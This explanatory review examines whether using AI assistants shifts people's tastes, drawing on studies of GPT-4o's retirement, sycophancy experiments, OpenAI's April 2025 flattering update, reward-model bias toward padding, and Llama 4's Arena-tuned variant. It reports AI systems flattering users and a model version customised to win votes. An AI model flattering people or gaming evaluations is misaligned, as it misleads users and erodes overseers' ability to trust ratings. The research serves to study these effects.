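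These differences support the idea that some people lost a quality they valued, but they don't show when those people began to value it. Surge AI did not report whether its evaluators had used GPT-4o before. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so many probably had, and some may have recognised its style without seeing its name. If half of the evaluators were regular users who favoured GPT-4o and half were newcomers who favoured GPT-5, the overall result could still be close to even.

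VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a less controlled comparison, a public voting site where visitors chose between unlabelled answers over several rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. Some posted their results on social media, where opinion was again divided. The voters had chosen to take the test, and those who shared their results may have differed from those who didn't.

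First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025) reports that the site's creator told both models to give short, unformatted answers because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart. This made the models harder to identify, but it also removed much of what people were arguing about. Someone who loved GPT-4o's long, emotional replies could not vote for them. Neither comparison could reproduce a relationship or a way of working that had developed over months.

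A better test would compare newcomers with experienced users on the same pairs of answers. But the experienced users might favour GPT-4o because people who liked it from the start had used it more. Researchers could test whether use itself creates the preference by randomly assigning new users to one model for several weeks, then having everyone judge answers from both models without being told which model wrote them. If each group favoured the model it had used, experience would be the likely cause.

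The exact version of GPT-4o that Surge AI used is no longer easy to test, because OpenAI removed it from its service for developers on 17 February 2026. According to Wu, the most recent dated version still available in August was an earlier one, from November 2024. Researchers who saved answers from the removed version can still ask people to rate them, but they can't have new users talk with it for weeks.

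### Why vocal users cannot stand for all users

Most people who post under #keep4o have already decided that they want GPT-4o back. Their posts can therefore show why they want it, but not how common that wish is. Even a search for all posts about GPT-5 would exaggerate the discontent if unhappy people post more often. Suppose 10 million people switch models and 2% of them are upset. If 5% of the upset users and 0.1% of the others post about it, upset users will write 10,000 posts and everyone else will write 9,800. The upset 2% would then account for about half of the posts.

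A few people can also write a large share of the posts. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79, while more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. Wu's sample averages nearly ten posts per account. Both studies report shares of posts, not people, so a few persistent users could make one reason look more common than it was. People may also express themselves more dramatically in public than in a survey.

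Rahimzadeh and colleagues didn't use a protest hashtag, but they warn that Reddit's AI forums probably attract more technical users and early adopters. These users may be more likely to notice a new model or depend on a particular one.

Some people who didn't post about GPT-5 may have disliked it but adapted, stopped using ChatGPT, or not known that they could complain. Free users who missed GPT-4o couldn't show it by selecting the old model. To estimate how many people minded the change, OpenAI could have offered both models under neutral names to a random sample of users, including free ones, and recorded which model they kept using.

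## Experiments with flattering and supportive assistants

Some of the people who missed GPT-4o may have come to like its warmth by using it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) similarly raises the possibility that users get used to affirmation after long exposure to *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise people more than is warranted.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether using a flattering assistant changes people's standards. Experiments have shown that many people like flattery the first time an assistant offers it, and that talking to an AI about personal matters can make people more willing to do so again. But people who like flattery from the first conversation didn't acquire that taste through use, and people may return to an assistant because they have learned that it is useful. To show standard drift, researchers would need to find that people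 rate the same answer differently after weeks with a flattering assistant, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

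OpenAI believes that the thumbs ratings it had added as a reward signal sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal gives a plain answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs ratings count for 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training would then make the assistant more flattering even if users' tastes had not changed.

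OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

OpenAI missed the problem before launch partly because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

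OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The GPT‑4o update was fully available for only about three days, and OpenAI published no ratings that show anyone changing their mind, so this is weak evidence that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. Those who complained may have disliked the new tone from the first answer.

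### Liking flattery at first sight

People tend to rate flattering answers more highly when they first see them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. In both, participants rated a sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic AI again for similar questions.

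The advantage of sycophantic assistants seems to come from how the conversation feels. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 US adults discussed a personal problem with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told the sycophantic version to support the user's views, and used a language model to remove any affirming language from the neutral version's answers before participants saw them. After one conversation, participants rated the sycophantic version 0.73 standard deviations higher for validation and recognition of their strengths, 0.54 higher for emotional support, and 0.39 higher for giving them confidence about what to do next. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

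In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three versions of an assistant: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and a challenging one that questioned their views. The versions were labelled only A, B and C, and each conversation lasted three turns. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

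These preferences appeared within minutes, so they did not come from long exposure during the experiments. Participants could still have acquired them earlier, since the experiments took place in 2026, when many people had already used agreeable assistants. If so, frequent AI users should have favoured the sycophantic version more strongly. But in the experiment with 391 people, how often participants used AI did not significantly affect how they rated the two versions. This is weak evidence against an acquired preference, because the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference and frequent users may differ from other people in ways besides their AI use.

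### Whether people choose the same assistant again

People who say they would use an assistant again don't have to act on it, so in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave people a choice that could have real consequences. Each of 1,510 US adults made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Before six or seven of them, they talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Sometimes it was an ordinary chatbot, and sometimes the researchers had also told it to help people feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards. This instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning from 62% to 77%.

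After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. On average, people asked to keep the same chatbot 65% of the time. Extra flattery reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The drop could be due to chance, but any preference for extra flattery, if there is one, is probably tiny. People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the share who asked for the same chatbot by about 5.6 percentage points.

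The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that a majority chose flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one whose affirming language they had removed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with an ordinary chatbot that already flattered people and mostly raised arguments on their side. People may want some affirmation but no more than current assistants provide. The topics also differed, and a person who wants to feel understood in a family quarrel may not want much encouragement when estimating a tax bill.

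Neither experiment shows how these preferences develop. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment took about an hour, and participants used both chatbots in random order. People who used AI at least weekly rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did. This might suggest that experience with AI doesn't generally make people stricter, but people who find AI useful are also more likely to use it every week.

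*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

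Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But judging by their own counts, the human conversations probably caused most of the difference between the groups. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 358 (67.7%) had wanted an AI from the start, and that share rose by only 2.4 points after the conversation. Of the 415 who talked to a person, 258 (62.2%) had wanted an AI, and that share fell by 16.7 points. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but probably not enough to explain such an uneven change. The share probably fell partly because people found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected.

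These experiments also show that ratings don't always match later choices. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got a person rated the conversation lower for empathy than those who got an AI, but were more likely to choose a person next time. A system that recorded only the ratings would have missed this.

A month-long trial gives stronger evidence of a shift toward AI. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, analysed data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

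| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use alone did not change people's preferences, because the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day. People may instead have learned from experience that ChatGPT could discuss personal matters well. That would change what they expected from it but not necessarily the standard they applied to its answers.

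The trial didn't vary how flattering ChatGPT was. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, but people who share more feelings also give an assistant more to validate. The researchers analysed data from fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many didn't complete the tasks or surveys. If people who disliked personal conversations with ChatGPT were especially likely to drop out, the results would exaggerate the shift.

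Earlier reports on the same trial focused on well-being. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use among its planned outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports small increases in dependence and problematic use, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. A person may also come to depend on an assistant without rating its answers any differently.

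### Ratings over days and weeks

If people acquire a taste for a supportive assistant, they should like it more as they use it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found this pattern. Participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and the researchers analysed the 992 who finished and were attentive enough. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third's had no personal information. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. These ratings rose at much the same rate in every group, so the researchers attribute the increases to repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

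Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group that used none. They asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs used the same fixed version of GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations. People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

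Kirk and colleagues (2025) found the clearest sign of boredom in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with users and followed people for a month. People liked the relationship-seeking AI at first, but its appeal faded with use. They preferred moderate warmth to very little or a great deal, and too much was especially unpopular over longer periods.

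| Rating | Study | Change with repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Akbulut and colleagues | Up 0.15 points a session |
| Competence and usefulness | Akbulut and colleagues | Each up 0.14 points a session |
| Appropriateness of responses | Akbulut and colleagues | No change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Small rise, steeper with the sycophantic AI than the neutral one |
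| Mood and certainty after a conversation | Ibrahim and colleagues | Level or slightly down |
| Appeal of a relationship-seeking AI | Kirk and colleagues | High at first, then down |
| Helpfulness of emotional conversations | Kirk and colleagues | Down 0.28 points a session |

The studies used different scales, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable. Timing may partly explain why the changes went in different directions. People may like an assistant more during the first few days, as they learn how to use it, and tire of it over the following weeks. But the studies also used different models and topics, and nobody has tracked the same ratings from the first day to the end of a month in all of these settings.

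Kirk and colleagues argue that people get used to a warm AI's pleasantness but not its usefulness, since ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable. Their results for emotional conversations fit this less well, because the helpfulness of those conversations fell even faster than their appeal. People may have had less to gain from each further conversation about their feelings.

None of these changes counts as standard drift by itself, because people rated a new conversation each time. In the Google DeepMind study, people also revealed more about themselves each day, even when the chatbot had no memory, so it may have been giving better advice by the fifth day. The topic also changed each day. An assistant that praises everyone in much the same words may instead become less useful by the tenth conversation, even if the user's standard hasn't changed.

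Comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one helps with some of these problems. Getting better at explaining themselves, or growing tired of the surveys, should have affected people in both groups. But the feeling of being understood was the only measure that clearly grew faster with the sycophantic AI. From early on, people who used the sycophantic AI were more inclined to seek advice from it, compared with friends and family, than people who used the neutral AI, and they remained so. This looks more like an immediate preference that lasted than one that developed over three weeks.

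Researchers could separate these possibilities by having both groups rate the same two saved answers, one plain and one flattering, before and after the three weeks. Suppose everyone first gives the plain answer 5.2 points and the flattering one 5.0, and only the group with the sycophantic AI changes its ratings. If its ratings fall to 4.8 and 4.6, its threshold has risen. If they change to 4.9 and 5.3, it has come to like flattery more. If the plain answer stays at 5.2 but the flattering one falls to 4.5, the group has tired of flattery.

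The results so far also complicate OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral AI. A developer that measured satisfaction over those weeks might still have chosen the sycophantic AI. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that longer tests would count against a very warm assistant, but perhaps not against a moderately warm one.

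People sometimes became less wary with use. After the first day, people whose Google DeepMind chatbot had been told to personalise its advice were less inclined to follow that advice than people with the ordinary chatbot were. Their willingness then rose over the following days, and it rose faster among those whose chatbot used the survey profile than in the ordinary group.

### Effects on how people judge one another

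A flattering assistant might also change the standard by which people judge their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who had used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Those with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

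Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises people's standards for human relationships. This resembles a threshold shift, although people are judging a conversation with a friend rather than an AI's answer. In another of their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations among 592 people). But people were predicting a conversation that had not happened, so the result does not show that they would have judged it more harshly.

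People's interactions may also have actually become worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and people were more inclined to act on it. Someone who follows such advice in a dispute could have a less pleasant week with friends even if they don't hold those friends to a higher standard. The researchers tested a related explanation, that sycophantic AI makes people blame the other person more. They found no such effect after one conversation in a test with 1,099 people, but the test could not rule out effects that build up over three weeks.

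Google DeepMind's study found something similar with a chatbot that wasn't deliberately made flattering. After five days, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or only remembered earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile from the survey did not. But all of them spent the week discussing matters such as strained relationships, which might itself make people hesitate to confide in others, and no group had the same discussions without an AI.

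The social satisfaction result has a similar limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group that used no AI, but during the three weeks that group did not take the surveys that measured social satisfaction. The difference between the other two groups could therefore mean that the sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their social lives, that the neutral AI made them more satisfied, or both.

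## Long and heavily formatted answers

AI assistants often write long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. Reading such answers every day might cause a taste shift, in which someone comes to see a short, plain paragraph as a poor answer even if they once preferred it.

People rate longer answers more highly, and they already did in 2023, when many of them had barely used an assistant. In one careful test, they also liked lists about as much as reward models did. There is much less evidence on whether using an assistant strengthens these preferences, because the main studies measured them only once or among a changing group of voters.

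### What people reward and what they ask for

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the same team as the study of Arena votes, compares what people say they want from an assistant with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how much seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe, mattered to them. They then wrote their own prompts, up to four models answered each one, and the participants rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100.

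Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length added 5.6 points, after Chen and colleagues controlled for other features of the answer and for the model that wrote it. Lists, headings and bold text together raised ratings by 1.9 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered them by 2.1. People also saw longer answers as slightly more factual and answers with lists as slightly more helpful. Someone who wants facts may therefore reward length without meaning to.

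Longer answers may have contained more of what people needed. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the longer one still tended to do better, though by only 1.8 points per standard deviation. The answers were also short by today's standards. The researchers who collected PRISM had told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so we can't infer from these ratings that people would prefer three pages to one.

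Participants could comment after each conversation. Chen and colleagues found that in these comments, 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. Both figures are probably too low, because the search missed about four in five such requests. The word limit also explains why so few people asked for shorter answers. Even so, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The relative importance participants had given to the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

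People differed considerably in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. The average preference for length can therefore change when different people do the rating, just as an average rejection rate can.

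Heavy use of AI cannot explain most of this preference. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025. Only 5.3% of them had used a language model daily in 2023, and 19.4% had never used one. If these shares held for all PRISM participants and only daily users rewarded length, each standard deviation of extra length would have had to raise daily users' ratings by about 105 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

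PRISM dates from a year after ChatGPT's release, so even occasional use might have taught people to like fuller answers. People probably liked clear layouts before ChatGPT. According to 2009 research cited by Chen and colleagues, a message that is easy to read seems better to people regardless of its substance. This may not explain a preference for long answers, though, since they may be harder to read than short ones.

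### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a second version of its ranking that adjusts for style. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes the method, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model used for the ordinary ranking.

In the ordinary model, the log odds that model A beats model B are *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>, the difference between their strength scores. The adjusted model is

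log odds = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature (length, lists, headings or bold text), and each *γ* is the weight voters give that feature.

To calculate *z* for length, LMSYS counts the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer and divides the difference by the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescales the result so it can compare the weights of different features.

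The regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because that length varies from prompt to prompt. If models win more often on prompts where they write more than their opponents, the regression attributes that advantage to length. A model that always writes long answers then gets less credit for its wins.

LMSYS estimated the weights in three ways:

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
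|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headings | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Length matters far more than formatting. Lists have a weight of 0.111 when the statistical model excludes length, but that weight falls by almost three quarters when length is included. Much of the apparent preference for lists on Arena was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists.

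Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log odds of 0.405, or a lead of about 70 points on the chess scale. If A's answers are typically one unit longer on LMSYS's rescaled measure, length accounts for 0.249 of the log odds. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a 54% chance of winning, or a lead of 27 points. If A's answers also had one more unit of lists, headings and bold text, the lead would shrink to 14 points.

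The adjustment changed several models' ranks substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled people because it was a small, cheap model. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks. It also found that Claude refused slightly too many requests, so some of GPT-4o-mini's wins had little to do with layout.

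Adjusting a ranking for length doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of quality, because an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges that its method cannot fully separate length from accuracy. The weight on length reflects both users' taste for long answers and the value of what the extra words add. That weight could rise if developers trained their models to use extra words better, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

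### Llama 4 in spring 2025

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That score put it in second place. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers found Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms.

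LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons that included the experimental version. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters.

With the style adjustment, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd without the adjustment. If the two versions had differed only in length, lists, headings and bold text, the adjustment should have brought the experimental one much closer to the standard one. The gap suggests that they also differed in other ways that voters cared about, though ranks are a rough guide because many models had similar scores.

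Tone probably affected ratings too. LMArena later extended its adjustment to include the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which another model labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this change, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates aren't adjusted for quality, so they may partly reflect better models also being more cheerful.

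Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, despite the general preference for cheerful answers. LMArena thinks this is because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them.

Voters favoured the experimental Maverick without knowing which model had written each answer. But by April 2025 many of them had probably used AI assistants for a year or more, so their votes can't show whether they had always liked long, enthusiastic answers or had learned to like them.

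### Reward models and padded answers

A reward model may favor certain features more strongly than the people whose ratings it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. A language model then rewrote this new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left the original out of the comparison. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, and this procedure exposes both versions to those changes.

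Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view. On average, the reward models disagreed with that majority 39.4% of the time. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did, but only about 15% for lists. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from people, with the reward models copying it fairly accurately.

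The models and people disagreed more about padding. The models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, even though the extra words added little. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial models as judges, including GPT-4o, and found that these models differed most from people on padding and vagueness. In ordinary ratings, longer answers usually contain more information, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself. People can more easily notice when a particular answer is long but empty.

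A good deal of the 39.4% could be ordinary disagreement between people. In the study by Bansal, Dang and Grover, a fourth annotator differed from three others on about 37% of pairs, though that study used different answers and a different scoring rule. The way Bharadwaj and colleagues handled ties may also have raised the figure. People could call a pair a tie, but the formula counts anything other than a majority for the altered version as a vote against it. If people saw no difference, a reward model that scored the altered version slightly higher would be counted as wrong.

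The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real bias, because random disagreement would not push people and models in opposite directions. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could learn from such pairs that a list is a sign of a good answer, without learning when a list is useful.

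Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on new pairs. They took answers that people had rejected, added a feature such as padding, and kept them marked as rejected. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and disagreement over lists rose by 4.7 points because the models had learned to penalise a layout that people liked. A developer that treats every formatting preference as an error may therefore make its answers worse.

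Training on human preferences can also make an assistant wordier. Kirk and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model directly on the 2023 PRISM ratings. The trained versions' first answers averaged about 355 characters, up from 306 for the original model. The participants returned in 2025 and preferred the trained versions in blind comparisons. Adjusting for length removed much of that advantage, but the version tailored to each participant's own ratings kept a significant lead.

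Ratings can therefore lead to longer answers, which people then read every day. But this would change their standards only if reading longer answers made them prefer long answers more than they did before.

### Whether the taste grows with use

If the same people gave more weight to length or formatting as they used assistants more, that would be evidence of an acquired taste. The answers they compare need to be matched in quality, because newer models may write long answers that are actually better.

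The returning PRISM participants come closest to this. Between 2023 and 2025, the share using language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76% of participants used them more often than before. In 2025 they clearly preferred longer answers. Each extra 100 characters, about a third of a typical first answer, multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so an answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen 61% of the time.

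That figure can't be compared with the 5.6 points from 2023, so it doesn't show a change. The two studies used different scales, adjusted for different things and covered different models. A better comparison would apply one regression to the opening answers that the same 530 people liked best in each year. Even then, the answers would come from 21 models in 2023 and a few Llama versions in 2025, so a larger weight on length might only mean that the extra words had become more useful.

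These people's stated preferences changed little. When shown the description of a good assistant that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues sorted the descriptions by theme and found that only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%. This is only weak evidence against a large change in taste, because people often reward length without mentioning it and could have come to want longer answers without revising their descriptions.

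PRISM also recorded how familiar each person was with language models in 2023. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between more and less experienced people in how closely their ratings matched their stated priorities. The same data could show whether experienced people gave length more weight, but that wouldn't establish that using AI was the cause, because people who already liked long answers may have used AI more.

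LMArena (2025) analyzed Arena votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and found that the weights on style were "fairly stable" over time. If reading formatted answers quickly created a taste for them, the weights should have risen as voters gained experience. But three months is a short time, and many voters may have acquired the taste long before. New voters could also have hidden a change among the regular ones. Researchers could look for such a change in the older Arena log by estimating whether the weight on length rises with the number of votes a person has already cast.

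A randomised experiment like the one suggested for GPT-4o and GPT-5 would give a clearer answer. For six weeks, one group would use an assistant that writes long answers with headings and lists, and the other would use a version that gives the same information in a few plain sentences. Both groups would choose between pairs of saved answers before and after the six weeks. The double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used could produce these pairs. Some pairs should differ only in formatting and others only in length, to measure the two preferences separately.

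Suppose both groups begin with a weight of 0.25 on length, so they choose an answer one unit longer 56% of the time. If the weight rises to 0.40 (60% of the time) among people with the wordy assistant and stays at 0.25 among the others, the wordy assistant has strengthened its users' preference for length. If the weight rises equally in both groups, something else caused the rise, such as general experience with AI. The change is modest, so with 20 pairs per person before and 20 after, each group would need nearly 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person's choices are independent of one another.

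Part of any rise could come from practice at skimming. People who read long answers every day may get better at using headings to find what they need, which would make the same long answer more useful to them. This would still count as a taste shift. To see how much of it came from skimming, researchers could time people as they looked for a fact in long and short answers before and after the six weeks.

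It may be too late to run this experiment on people who have never used AI. By September 2025, only 2.1% of the returning PRISM participants had never used a language model. Researchers could still vary what people read from now on, but a small effect might mean only that most participants had already acquired the taste.

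## Familiarity with machine-written text

Besides length and formatting, chatbots' style includes stock words and upbeat endings that recur across their answers. Someone who reads these answers every day might come to like the style just because it is familiar. This change in taste would be an example of the mere exposure effect.

The evidence weakly suggests that people come to like machine-written text more with use, but the true effect could be zero. People who often write with chatbots get good at recognising machine-written text, and readers give a text lower ratings when they think an AI wrote it. Familiarity could therefore raise or lower ratings.

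### How repetition affects liking

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that encountering something repeatedly is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant any condition that lets a person perceive the thing. Some of his evidence was that more common words tend to have more pleasant connotations. That could be because people talk more about things they like, so he also varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols.

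In most later experiments, participants see some items more often than others and then rate how much they like each one (Gordon and Holyoak, 1983). They usually prefer the items they have seen more often. Across 208 experiments, the average correlation between exposure and liking is about 0.26, so exposure accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in liking. Results vary a good deal, even for the same kind of item. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports a large effect for photographs of faces, while *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, describes a study of faces that found none.

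One explanation is *processing fluency*. People find familiar things easier to take in, and they like them more because that ease feels pleasant. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* compares this with a rival explanation, that people are wary of anything new and relax after encountering it a few times without harm. Either could apply to chatbots. A regular user knows roughly where an answer will put its main point and can read it with less effort, and someone who was once uneasy about AI may stop worrying.

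In many experiments, liking grows with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Across 268 curves from 81 articles, however, liking typically rose and then fell. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 presentations reliably increase liking, but for some kinds of item the effect reverses, especially at 30 or more.

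Boredom may explain the decline. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor model in which people first enjoy learning that a new thing is harmless, then tire of it. They may tire of simple things sooner than complex ones. A daily user could read thirty chatbot answers in a week, but each answer has new content, so boredom might set in late, or only with recurring parts such as a stock opening sentence.

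The effect of familiarity also depends on the first impression. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions. They came to find neutral and mildly pleasant odours more pleasant, but their opinion of unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. If the same is true of writing, readers who are indifferent to a chatbot's style could come to like it as it becomes familiar, but readers who already dislike it would not.

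### From a repeated item to a repeated style

The classic experiments show people the same item repeatedly, but chatbot users rarely read the same answer twice. They see the same style in new texts, so the effect would apply to them only if it carried over from one text to another.

There is some evidence that familiarity with a pattern can make people like new examples of it. After Gordon and Holyoak showed people letter strings that followed hidden rules, those people preferred new strings that followed the same rules to strings that broke them. In other experiments, people came to like new items that resembled the repeated ones, and even some that did not. These results may not apply to AI answers, because letter strings are very different from prose and readers judge an answer mainly on what it says.

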